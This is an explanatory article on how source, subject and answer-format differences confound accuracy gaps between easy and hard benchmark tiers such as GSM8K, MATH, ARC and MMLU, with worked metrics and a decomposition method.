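# Source and subject differences between easy and hard benchmark tiers

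## What easy and hard tiers are and what the gap between them measures

Researchers who test language models often sort questions into tiers, each treated as one level of difficulty, such as grade school, high school or competition. Among other things, they use the tiers to test whether a model trained only on easy questions can answer hard ones, an ability called easy-to-hard generalization. The easy and hard questions often come from different datasets. The hard questions then also differ in wording, topic and answer format, so a drop in accuracy between tiers combines the effect of difficulty with the effects of these other differences.

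*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (Yadav, Yadav and Goyal, 2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, and tested them on MATH, a dataset of high-school competition problems with difficulty labels from level 1 to level 5. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, solved 54.1% of the competition problems, and its accuracy in algebra fell from 93.6% at level 1 to 34.3% at level 5. Another copy of that model, trained on MATH itself, solved 51.2% of the test problems, and its accuracy in algebra fell from 88.8% to 29.3%. Both copies lost between 59 and 60 points in algebra, so training on grade-school problems can hardly be the cause of the drop.

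The GSM8K copy's small advantage is weaker evidence. The observed difference is 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 if the two results are treated as independent samples of 1,892 problems. The training recipes also differed. The GSM8K copy went through its reinforcement-learning data twice at a higher learning rate, and the MATH copy received larger rewards for harder problems. It is safer to conclude only that training on easy problems did not measurably hurt this model, even though its accuracy fell steeply with difficulty.

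### Why supervision may have to come from easy problems

Training on a task usually requires correct answers or reliable judgements of answers. These are cheap to get for easy questions, but hard questions need experts, who are expensive and still make mistakes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites error rates as high as 40% among PhD holders and PhD students on sufficiently specialised physics problems. Some questions nobody can label at all, and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics as an example. If training on easy problems also made a model good at hard ones, people could supervise it only where their own judgement is good and rely on generalization for the rest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists this as one of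 two approaches to training AI agents for research tasks whose results humans cannot readily check. The other is to break such a task into parts that they can check.

Labels on easy questions are more reliable than labels on hard ones, but they still contain errors. *SWI* (2025) describes GSM8K-Platinum, a revision of the grade-school arithmetic test set GSM8K that corrects wrong answers and removes badly written questions. The ratio of errors between easy and hard labels is what matters. Hase and colleagues simulated labels that were wrong twice as often on college science questions as on high-school ones. Once the error rates reached 10% for the easy labels and 20% for the hard ones, training on the easy data gave better accuracy on the hard questions than training on the hard data did.

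The case for easy supervision therefore depends on how well the skill carries over, and the published results conflict. Hase and colleagues found that easy training data was usually almost as good as hard data, while *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that generalization is limited and weakens as the gap between training and test difficulty grows. Weighing these results requires knowing which questions each study compared.

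### Source, subject and difficulty

A source is the dataset, exam or collection process that questions come from, along with its authors, style and answer format. A source shift is a change of source between two tiers, whether or not difficulty also changes. A subject shift is a change in the topics tested or in their proportions.

Subject shift can occur within a single source. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) reports that MATH contains 12,500 problems across seven subjects. On the level 5 problems, the 3-billion-parameter model that Yadav and colleagues trained on GSM8K solved 34.3% in algebra, 18.4% in number theory, 14.5% in counting and probability, and 12.0% in geometry. This model would therefore score about 22 points lower on a level 5 geometry test than on a level 5 algebra test, although both tests would have the same difficulty label. The label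 doesn't show whether level 5 geometry is harder than level 5 algebra or this model is just worse at geometry.

Domain shift here means source shift and subject shift combined, excluding any change in difficulty. The literature often uses the term more broadly. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) defines a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and outputs, and a domain shift as any change in that distribution. By that definition, moving from the easy half of an exam to its hard half is a domain shift. The narrower sense is useful for separating a change in difficulty from a change in source or subject.

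Source and difficulty can each change without the other, which gives four kinds of comparison:

| | Similar difficulty | Different difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Same source** | Two random halves of the level 5 problems in MATH | MATH levels 1–3 against MATH levels 4–5 |
| **Different source** | Hard problems from MATH against hard problems from Omni-MATH, a separate mathematics benchmark | GSM8K against MATH |

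Two random halves of one level differ only by chance, so the accuracy difference between them indicates how much noise to expect. Sun and colleagues divide MATH after level 3. This keeps the problem authors and the answer format constant, although the mix of subjects can still vary by level. Their training data is more mixed than their test data, because one of their two training sets also contains GSM8K problems. They kept all of these because they are typically easier than MATH problems.

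Changing the source of hard training problems did little harm in *Projected Distillation* (2026). A model trained on hard Omni-MATH problems did about as well on unseen hard MATH problems as a model trained on hard MATH problems. On 127 problems, the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts was 0.362 for the model trained on Omni-MATH and 0.354 for the model trained on MATH. The two training sets are only approximately matched in difficulty, because a shared label of "hard" makes them similar at best.

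Comparisons such as GSM8K against MATH remain common, although the datasets differ in much more than difficulty. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) takes its very easy training problems from GSM8K and its very hard ones from DeepMath-103K, using only problems rated above 8 on that dataset's difficulty scale of 1 to 9. It trains with on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's assessment of the student's own attempts. The final average scores of the two groups differed by less than two points. Difficulty may have had little effect, or the difficulty of one set and the style of the other may have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

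The difference between sources can be much larger. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained a classifier on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to material that included proposed solutions to GSM8K problems. A failure on the GSM8K solutions could come from the extra reasoning steps or from the change from a bare comparison to a worked solution in prose. These two kinds of change can have different effects. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on simple instances of a planning task helped with complex instances under nearly every training method, but transfer to the same procedure in another representation was much harder.

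### Two quantities called the easy-to-hard gap

Writers use "the gap" for two different subtractions. Let $A(X \to Y)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on $X$ and tested on $Y$, with $E$ for the easy tier and $H$ for the hard tier. For a model trained on easy data,

$$\text{score gap} = A(E \to E) - A(E \to H)$$

$$\text{transfer loss} = A(H \to H) - A(E \to H)$$

The score gap is the difference between one model's scores on easy and hard questions, and it can be computed for any model, however trained. Transfer loss is the difference in scores on a single set of questions between training on easy data and training on hard data. Only transfer loss bears directly on whether easy supervision can replace hard supervision, because only it includes the result of the hard supervision.

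Calderon and colleagues drew the same distinction for domain shifts in general, under the names "source drop" and "target drop", where "source" means the domain of the training data. Adding and subtracting $A(H \to H)$ gives the relation between the two:

$$\text{score gap} = \text{transfer loss} + [A(E \to E) - A(H \to H)]$$

The bracket is the drop in score from the easy tier to the hard tier when each model is trained on the tier it is tested on, so it involves no transfer. In a thought experiment from Calderon and colleagues, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on B, a drop of 15. A model trained on B scores 80 on B. The transfer loss is therefore 5, and the other 10 points are the drop that remains even with matched training. On a third domain, C, the model trained on A also scores 75, but a model trained on C scores only 70. The drop is again 15, but the transfer loss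 is −5. The GSM8K model at the start has this pattern.

Calderon and colleagues then measured more than 14,000 domain shifts in seven language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of product reviews. For models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, the bracketed difference accounted for 71% to 99% of the variance in the score gap, depending on the task, and for 25% to 55% of the variance in transfer loss. The first range is high partly because the score gap includes the bracketed difference by definition. Still, the score gap varied more than transfer loss in every task, and they conclude that a large score gap often reflects a harder target rather than a failure to generalize.

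When the easy and hard tiers come from different sources, differences between their questions can affect the score gap. Accuracy also falls if the hard tier has longer questions, less familiar topics, stricter rules for the form of the answer or more errors in its answer key, but subtracting one tier's score from the other's counts the whole drop as an effect of the tier. Yadav and colleagues removed one such difference in advance by keeping only the MATH problems whose answer is an integer or a fraction, which is close to the answer format in GSM8K.

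Transfer loss compares two models on the same test questions, so any quirks in those questions affect both. However, the models' training questions still differ in source as well as difficulty. The hard training questions come from the test's own source and share its phrasing, topics and answer format, while the easy ones come from elsewhere and do not. The difference between the models' scores therefore combines the benefit of training on hard questions with the benefit of training on familiar ones, so using transfer loss instead of the score gap does not remove the effect of source.

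Yadav and colleagues also trained a copy on MATH levels 1–3 alone, which scored 50.4%. That is 0.8 points below the copy trained on all of MATH, while the copy trained on GSM8K scored 2.9 points above it. These differences only approximate the loss from easy training as defined, because the full-MATH copy saw easy problems as well as hard ones. MATH levels 1–3 and GSM8K both count as easy, yet their results are 3.7 points apart. The two training sets differ in source, recipe and exact degree of easiness, and any of these could be responsible.

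### What "training" covers

Some of the procedures that go under this name do not alter the model at all.

- In-context learning places a few solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.
- Linear probing fits a simple linear classifier to the model's internal activations, again without changing the model.
- Fine-tuning continues to adjust the weights, or a small set of added weights, on examples with known answers.
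- Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and adjusts the weights so that answers with higher rewards become more likely.
- A reward model is a model trained to score answers; its scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning or help to choose among several candidate answers.

Hase and colleagues use ten or fewer examples for in-context learning and 160 for fine-tuning. They interpret the effect of so few examples as drawing out knowledge the model already had. Transfer loss may differ after training on thousands of problems.

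### Supervision Gap Recovered

A transfer loss of 3 points is small if hard training adds 30 points and large if it adds 4. Hase and colleagues therefore express the result as a ratio, Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on the hard test questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and with no training examples. In an invented example, the untrained model gets 40%, the easy-trained model 52% and the hard-trained model 55%. Easy training gains 12 points and hard training gains 15, so SGR is 12/15, or 80%. The missing 20% is the transfer loss of 3 points divided by the same 15 points, so any effect a change of source has on transfer loss carries over to SGR.

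SGR becomes unstable when hard training adds little accuracy. With a denominator of 15 points, a one-point error in the easy-trained accuracy moves SGR by about 7 percentage points. If the untrained, easy-trained and hard-trained accuracies are 40%, 41% and 42%, SGR is 50%, and the same error moves it to 0% or 100%. SGR can also mislead when hard training lowers accuracy. If accuracy is 40% untrained, 36% after easy training and 38% after hard training, SGR is (−4)/(−2), or 200%, even though easy training made the model worse.

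The uncertainty in published SGR estimates can be large. For Llama-2-70b with in-context learning, Hase and colleagues estimate an SGR of 0.96 ± 0.10 on the hard questions of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions divided by grade level. On StrategyQA, which has yes/no trivia questions that require several facts, they estimate 0.72 ± 0.93. That interval includes both no benefit from easy training and a larger benefit than hard training gives. The intervals differ partly because ARC had 1,588 hard test questions and StrategyQA had 427. Sun and colleagues compare accuracies directly instead of using a ratio of this kind, because their easy-trained models sometimes beat the models trained on every level.

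The source of the easy questions can also affect SGR through the untrained baseline. On the full GSM8K, Llama-2-70b scored 4.8% with no examples and 56.2% with eight solved ones. Eight examples can hardly have taught the model arithmetic, so part of the gain probably comes from seeing how to lay out a solution and where to put the answer. Easy questions from the test's own source show that layout as well as hard ones do, which raises SGR whatever their difficulty, but easy questions from another source may not show it. Hase and colleagues tried prompts with trivially simple questions in the right format on two other datasets, and concluded that format alone could not explain their results there.

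## Where easy and hard questions come from

Different teams built GSM8K and MATH in 2021, and neither team designed them as easy and hard versions of one test. Most other series of tiers that researchers rank by difficulty weren't designed as one test either. Their tiers began as school exams, contests, licensing tests or questions that people were paid to write.

### From word problems to contest mathematics

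OpenAI paid people to write GSM8K. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes hiring freelancers for the first thousand problems and then expanding the collection with Surge AI, a data-labelling company. The writers could use or modify questions generated by GPT-3, or write their own. No pupils ever sat the test. "Grade school" refers to the level of the mathematics. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and require nothing beyond early algebra, so a bright middle-school student could solve them all. They have no difficulty labels.

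The problems in MATH come from contests. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* lists among its sources the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, which are American competitions for school students. The AIME is the hardest of the three. In *HARP*, Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024) think that the MATH team copied the problems from an older version of Alcumus, the practice system of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a contest mathematics website.

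Paid contractors wrote the arithmetic questions in GSM8K. The questions in MATH come from contest setters and cover seven subjects, including geometry and number theory. GSM8K poses its questions as short stories in plain English about things like cookies, milk and schoolbooks, while MATH uses LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas, and describes its diagrams in drawing code. The answers in GSM8K are numbers. In MATH they can also be expressions such as polynomials or matrices, and the scoring program has to accept equivalent forms of the right answer.

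The written solutions used for training also differ. Cobbe and colleagues told GSM8K's writers to explain as much as possible, while the solutions in MATH skip so many steps that Sun and colleagues considered them hard for language models to imitate and trained on machine-written solutions instead. In early experiments, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model trained on MATH did slightly worse with steps (5.3%) than without them (6.9%). One would expect this contrast if the solutions in MATH were harder to learn from, but it is weak evidence on its own because the two models differ in size and family.

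### What level 5 means in MATH

The difficulty levels in MATH follow AoPS and are at least partly relative to the subject. According to *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, a subject's easiest problems get level 1 and its hardest get level 5. Prealgebra therefore has level 5 problems, even though the paper describes it as generally easier than precalculus. A level 5 problem in prealgebra need not be as hard as one in intermediate algebra.

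The paper also ties the levels to particular contests. The first few problems of an AMC 8, a middle-school contest, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5. A purely relative scale would not have such fixed points, so the levels are probably partly relative and partly absolute. Level 5 includes AIME problems in the subjects the AIME covers. Yue and colleagues found that prealgebra problems in their own collection tended to come from easier contests, so most level 5 prealgebra problems probably do too.

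That collection, HARP, allows an outside check. It contains 5,409 problems from the AMC, the AIME, the American olympiads and the predecessors of these contests. Yue and colleagues assigned each problem one of six levels, using AoPS's ratings of the contests. About 781 of HARP's short-answer problems also seem to be in MATH, and most of those rated level 5 in MATH are only level 3 or 4 in HARP. Both labels can be right, because HARP's scale extends to harder problems. A level is a rank within one dataset, so "level 5" problems from two datasets can differ greatly in difficulty.

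Because difficulty levels are relative to each subject, the score on a test that pools subjects depends on the mix. Suppose a model solves 80% of level 5 prealgebra problems and 30% of level 5 intermediate algebra problems. It scores 55% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 42.5% if intermediate algebra problems outnumber prealgebra problems three to one, though every problem is still labeled level 5. The subject labels are also partly a matter of choice. Yue and colleagues put some of the shared problems under precalculus because they involve trigonometric functions, while MATH has them under geometry.

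### AIME and olympiad problems

Researchers often use the AIME as a harder tier above MATH. Tiers drawn from the AMC and the AIME seem to share a source, because the Mathematical Association of America runs both contests, but their answer formats differ. AMC questions offer five choices, while AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Yue and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64.2% of a set of HARP questions when it had to produce the answer itself, and about 80% of the same questions when it saw the choices. Guessing at random among five choices on every question it could not otherwise solve would have raised its score only to about 71%, so guessing explains only part of the difference. The choices probably help in other ways too, for instance by showing the model that a wrong result is not among them. An easy tier with choices and a hard tier without them could therefore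 differ by about 16 points even if the underlying problems were the same. HARP's main test avoids this by requiring short answers throughout, and it leaves out 313 questions that make no sense without their choices.

The AIME is also small, with two 15-question exams a year. If a model solves half of those 30 questions, its score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so one year's AIME cannot be used to detect small gaps between models.

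Since the problems are public, models may have seen them in training. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose for nearly all ten models Yue and colleagues tested, but the Llama models improved slightly on the hardest problems, often switching to the right answer without justification. Yue and colleagues suspect those problems were in Llama's training data. If models have memorised more of the hard tier than of the easy one, the score gap between the tiers is too small.

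Olympiad problems often require proofs, which programs cannot easily mark. HARP's main test leaves out all 310 of its proof problems. *MathNet* (2026), a much larger olympiad collection, has 30,676 problems from 47 countries in 17 languages, with images as well as text. In MathNet's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% and GPT-5 solved 69.3%. MathNet's problems differ from the English word problems of GSM8K in language, medium and national tradition as well as in difficulty.

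In a benchmark that merges several sources, easy and hard questions can still come from different sources if each source clusters at particular levels. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) combines 4,585 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level benchmark, with 310 from HARP, and rates them all on one scale from 1 to 9. The HARP problems cluster at levels 6 and 7. They make up only 6% of the total, so they have little effect on the overall average, but their share of those two levels is probably larger. Comparing level 3 with level 7 would then also mean comparing different mixtures of sources.

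### Two ways to divide ARC

ARC is a set of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions for grades 3 to 9 (roughly ages 8 to 13), which researchers divide in two different ways. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues collected the questions for *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), mostly from American school exams. About two thirds come from a single anonymous provider.

The examiners who wrote the questions also assigned their grade levels. Hase and colleagues use these labels, counting grades 3 to 5 as easy and grade 8 as hard. School curricula move to new topics between those grades, so the easy and hard questions can differ in subject even though they are all school science. Clark and colleagues also note that each grade has both easy and difficult questions, so grade level is only a rough guide to difficulty.

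The dataset's own division, into ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, does not use grades. Clark and colleagues ran two simple programs on every question. One searched a large body of web text for a sentence that matched the question together with one of the possible answers. The other measured whether words from the question and words from each answer occur near each other more often than chance predicts. It used pointwise mutual information,

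$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability that the phrases $x$ and $y$ occur within the same ten-word window, and $p(x)p(y)$ is what that probability would be if they were independent. The program chose the answer with the highest average PMI over all pairs of phrases from the question and the answer. Questions that both programs got wrong went into the Challenge set, which has 2,590 questions. The other 5,197 form the Easy set.

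The Easy set includes a question about which property of air a barometer measures, because the web has many sentences such as "Air pressure is measured with a barometer." The Challenge set includes a question about which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" occurs unusually often near the wrong answers "hardness" and "mass".

This division leaves the two sets with nearly the same mix of grades and exams. Grade 8 accounts for 41.4% of the Challenge set and 41.2% of the Easy set. Based on Clark and colleagues' counts for 21 question sources, replacing about 7% of one set's questions would give it the other's mix of exams. The largest imbalance is in the New York Regents exams, which supply 4% of the Challenge set and 8% of the Easy set. Even if a model scored 30 points higher on its best exam than on its worst, the unequal mix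 could account for at most about 2 points of the gap between its Easy and Challenge scores.

The filter selects questions for which common word associations lead to a wrong answer, rather than directly selecting questions that pupils find hard. Chance also affects the split, because either program can pick the right answer by accident. Two programs that guessed independently among four answers would put 44% of all questions in the Easy set.

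The Challenge questions generally don't require obscure knowledge either. Clark and colleagues also released a collection of 14 million science sentences, and estimate that it mentions relevant knowledge for about 95% of the Challenge questions. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) likewise found that the collection often contained enough supporting text, although simple retrieval returned irrelevant sentences.

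The size of the gap may therefore depend on how closely a system resembles the filter. Clark and colleagues tested five more advanced systems that begin by retrieving sentences, and they scored 24 to 37 points higher on the Easy set than on the Challenge set. TableILP, which reasons over tables of facts, scored 36.2% on the Easy set and 27.0% on the Challenge set, a gap of only 9 points. But its tables covered little of the necessary knowledge, so the gap may be small because it also did poorly on the Easy set. Today's language models work very differently from the two 2018 programs used as the filter, so the same questions may not be hard for them.

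### The exams inside MMLU

MMLU's tiers draw on different exams, though all the questions are multiple-choice. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes 57 tests with 15,908 questions, which students collected from free online sources. Some subjects appear at more than one level, labeled elementary, high school, college or professional.

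MMLU's high-school psychology questions resemble those on the Advanced Placement exam, which American students can take for college credit. Its professional psychology questions come from practice material for the Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology, a licensing exam. The college mathematics questions resemble those on the GRE subject test for graduate school applicants, and the professional medicine questions are practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A study that compares MMLU's high-school and professional tiers can therefore contain a source shift even though all its questions come from one benchmark.

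The topics change too. High-school psychology covers behaviour, personality, emotions and learning, while professional psychology covers diagnosis and lifespan development. High-school mathematics includes algebra, trigonometry and calculus, while college mathematics includes differential equations and real analysis. Whether such a change counts as a subject shift or as greater difficulty is partly a matter of definition. Hase and colleagues list the need for specialised training as one thing that can make a question hard. But diagnosis may be no harder than personality theory for a model trained on many psychiatry textbooks.

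Level names also may not match difficulty for a model. GPT-3 scored 35.0% on college mathematics and 29.9% on elementary mathematics, where random guessing gives 25%. Some MMLU tasks have only 100 test questions, which means a standard error of almost 5 points at this accuracy, so the reversal could be chance, but there is no sign of the expected drop from elementary to college level. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the low elementary score to the amount of calculation in those questions.

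Hase and colleagues compare 1,143 high-school questions with 603 college questions. Both tiers cover mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science, so no subject appears in only one tier. The tiers can still differ in the proportion of questions from each subject, which reweighting can correct, and in the topics within each subject.

### Programming problems

Code benchmarks take their problems from websites where programmers practise or compete. APPS, a 2021 benchmark of 10,000 problems, has introductory, interview and competition tiers, and its sources include Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces. Codewars offers practice exercises, whereas AtCoder and Codeforces hold timed contests. If one site supplies most of the introductory problems and another most of the competition problems, the tiers differ in source much as GSM8K and MATH do.

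LiveCodeBench, from 2024, uses problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and bases its easy, medium and hard labels on the sites' own ratings. LeetCode and AtCoder rate difficulty by different rules, but their hard problems share a label. The sites also differ in answer format, since LeetCode users complete a function, while AtCoder and Codeforces users write a whole program that reads input and prints output. A comparison of tiers in such a benchmark should therefore start with a count of how many problems each site contributes to each tier.

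### FrontierMath

FrontierMath keeps more of these things constant. Epoch AI, a research institute, commissioned the problems from mathematicians and required answers that a program can check. In late 2024, Yue and colleagues described the benchmark as hundreds of problems that take even experts many hours, and put the best models' accuracy at 2%. Those problems became Tiers 1 to 3, and Tier 4 added 50 research-level problems in July 2025. Epoch AI set the rules for all four tiers, but Tier 4 came from a later round of writing and may have a different mix of mathematical fields.

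Problems written by experts also contain errors. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version of the benchmark that Epoch AI published in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and 43 problems remain in Tier 4. Such errors widen the score gap between tiers if the harder tier has more of them.

The table below shows what changes between the tiers of the main ladders. An entry without an arrow applies to both tiers.

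| Easy tier → hard tier | Writers | Intended test-takers | Topics | Answer format | Basis of the difficulty ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K → MATH | Paid contractors → contest setters | None → contest entrants | Arithmetic → seven subjects | Number → number or expression | OpenAI's design → AoPS levels, partly relative to subject |
| AMC → AIME | Contest setters for one association | Broad field of students → high scorers on the AMC | School mathematics without calculus | Five choices → whole number | Organiser's design, AoPS ratings |
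| ARC grades 3–5 → grade 8 | School examiners | Younger → older pupils | Science, following the curriculum | Multiple choice | Examiners' grade levels |
| ARC-Easy → ARC-Challenge | School examiners | Pupils in grades 3–9 | School science | Multiple choice | Failure of two simple programs |
| MMLU psychology, high school → professional | Authors of school-exam questions → authors of licensing practice questions | Pupils → future psychologists | Behaviour, personality → diagnosis, lifespan development | Four choices | Level of the exam |
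| APPS introductory → competition | Authors on several coding sites | Learners → contestants | Programming | Working code | Benchmark's authors |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 → Tier 4 | Mathematicians | None | Advanced → research mathematics | Answer that a program can check | Epoch AI's tiers |

GSM8K and MATH differ in every column, so their score gap is especially hard to interpret. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge differ only in the last column, but their difficulty ranking reflects which questions two old programs failed to answer correctly.

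### Why the score gap vanishes near the ceiling

Even with well-matched tiers, the size of the score gap depends on how strong the model is. The gap cannot be larger than the share of hard questions that the model gets wrong, and it cannot be larger than the model's accuracy on the easy questions:

$$\text{score gap} \le \min\left(1 - A_{\text{hard}},\; A_{\text{easy}}\right)$$

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that the odds of a correct answer, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, are always ten times higher on the easy tier than on the hard one. The tiers then stay equally far apart in difficulty for every model, but the score gap does not stay the same:

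| Accuracy on hard tier | Accuracy on easy tier | Score gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 4.3 |
| 5% | 34.5% | 29.5 |
| 24% | 75.9% | 51.9 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 8.9 |
| 97.6% | 99.8% | 2.2 |

Results on MATH show the lower end of this curve. The GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters solved about 15% of level 1 problems and about 4% of level 5 problems. The gap was only 11 points because the model could hardly solve the easy problems either. The model that Yadav and colleagues trained on GSM8K had a gap of 59 points between the same two levels in algebra.

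Scores on FrontierMath have since come close to the maximum. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when the tier appeared in July 2025. QbitAI, a technology news outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set. Astra then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A model that scores 97.6% on Tier 4 can score at most 2.4 points higher on an easier tier, even one made up of grade-school arithmetic. A gap this small is therefore no evidence that source and difficulty have stopped mattering.

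Transfer loss shrinks for the same reason. If a model trained on easy data already solves 97.6% of the hard questions, training on hard data can add at most 2.4 points.

Faulty questions also matter more when models answer nearly every question correctly. Cobbe and colleagues had workers solve all the GSM8K problems again, then repaired or removed those with conflicting answers. In a further check on a subset, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, which the paper takes as the share with serious errors or ambiguities. Such questions could account for the entire difference between two nearly solved tiers if their scores are only one or two points apart.

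Researchers also tend to bring in new sources when models saturate a benchmark. By late 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini solved 90.0% of MATH, and Yue and colleagues built HARP partly because MATH left little room for improvement. o1-mini solved 41.1% of the problems on HARP's hardest level. Replacing a saturated hard tier restores the score gap, but the new tier usually has different writers, selection rules or answer formats. Researchers can instead keep the old tiers and study weaker models, as Yadav and colleagues did on MATH.

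## How to define the share of the gap due to a change of source

Suppose a model scores 92% on an easy tier from source A and 41% on a hard tier from source B. Part of the 51-point gap may come from the change of source. Estimating that part requires a rule for dividing the gap. Two plausible rules, applied to the same set of scores, put the source's share at 73% and 16%.

### The subtraction argument

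The simplest rule relies on a within-source split. If the model scores 78% on medium questions from A, it has lost 14 points to difficulty inside one source. Subtracting these from the 51 leaves 37 points, which the argument counts as domain shift. It has three premises:

1. The within-source split measures the effect of difficulty alone.
2. The split spans the same range of difficulty as the cross-source comparison.
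3. The effects of difficulty and source add up.

Premise 1 is false if anything besides difficulty changes within the source. School science topics change between grades 3 and 8, and the mix of subjects in MATH can vary by level. If the harder half also has more errors in its answer key, the split overstates the effect of difficulty and the remainder understates domain shift. Inaccurate difficulty labels have the opposite effect because they put some hard questions in the easy half and some easy ones in the hard half. The split then understates the effect of difficulty, and the remainder overstates domain shift.

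Premise 2 is probably the one that fails most often. Hase and colleagues, for instance, split GSM8K into problems with two or three reasoning steps and problems with six or more. Even the longest need only grade-school arithmetic, so the split covers little of the difference in difficulty between GSM8K and contest mathematics. Subtraction would count the rest of that difference as domain shift. The invented example has the same problem, because A's medium questions are much easier than B's hard tier. If the model scores 70% on B's medium questions, it loses 29 points between B's medium and hard questions. Subtracting that drop instead of A's leaves 22 points, or 43% of the gap, although the model and the tiers are unchanged.

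Premise 3 is false if a change of source lowers scores more at one difficulty than at another. For example, an unfamiliar answer format may have no effect on scores for one-step problems but lower them a lot for problems that the model can barely solve. Testing this requires experiments that vary source and difficulty separately.

### Matching the questions on difficulty

A sounder method compares the two sources only at difficulties that occur in both. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) develops the general form of this method, called DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition). DISDE splits the drop in a model's performance from a training distribution to a target distribution into three terms. In the basic version, the terms separate a change in the inputs from a change in how the inputs relate to the correct outputs. Any variable $Z$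 that describes the examples, including metadata such as a difficulty rating, can replace the inputs.

Let $Z$ be difficulty, and let $a_A(z)$ and $a_B(z)$ be the model's accuracy on questions of difficulty $z$ from each source. $E_A$ and $E_B$ are averages over the difficulties in the easy and hard tiers, and $E_S$ is an average over a shared distribution $S$ of difficulties found in both. Cai and colleagues write the sum in terms of loss. In terms of accuracy it becomes

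$$
\begin{aligned}
E_A[a_A(Z)] - E_B[a_B(Z)] ={}& E_A[a_A(Z)] - E_S[a_A(Z)] && \text{(difficulty within A)}\\
&+ E_S[a_A(Z) - a_B(Z)] && \text{(source)}\\
&+ E_S[a_B(Z)] - E_B[a_B(Z)] && \text{(difficulty within B)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The left side is the score gap. The within-A term is the accuracy the model loses between the easy tier as a whole and A's questions at the shared difficulties. The source term is the further loss between those questions and equally difficult questions from B. The within-B term is the loss between these B questions and the hard tier as a whole. The intermediate averages cancel, so the three terms always add up to the gap, and premise 3 is no longer needed.

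Cai and colleagues choose the shared distribution so that a difficulty counts most when it is common in both tiers:

$$s(z) \propto \frac{p(z)\,q(z)}{p(z)+q(z)}$$

where $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ are the shares of the easy and hard tiers that have difficulty $z$. The following invented figures are consistent with the scores above.

| Difficulty level | Share of easy tier (A) | Accuracy on A | Share of hard tier (B) | Accuracy on B | Weight in S |
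|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | – | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 88% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 68% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | – | 50% | 18% | 0% |

The model averages 92% on the easy tier and 41% on the hard tier. With equal weight on levels 2 and 3, it averages 78% on A and 70% on B. The 51-point gap consists of 14 points for difficulty within A, 8 points for the source and 29 points for difficulty within B. The source share is 8/51, or about 16%. Subtracting A's split had overstated this share because it counted the 29 points for difficulty within B as part of the source effect.

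Each question gets a weight equal to the probability that a question of its difficulty comes from the other tier. If the tiers are equally large, that probability is 20% for a level 2 question from A and 80% for a level 3 question from A. Level 2 questions are four times as common as level 3 questions in the easy tier, so the two levels have equal total weight. Cai and colleagues estimate the probability by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, but with only four levels it can be calculated by counting the questions at each level.

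The source term is less precise than the scores it comes from. If each tier in the example has 500 questions, the easy tier has only 50 at level 3, and these carry half the weight in A's average of 78%. The hard tier's 50 questions at level 2 also carry half the weight in its average. The standard error of the 8-point source term is then almost 5 points, so the result would be compatible with no source effect.

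### What the source term contains

The source term includes every difference between questions of equal rated difficulty, such as wording, answer format, subject, and errors in the answer key. It also includes any part of difficulty that the rating misses.

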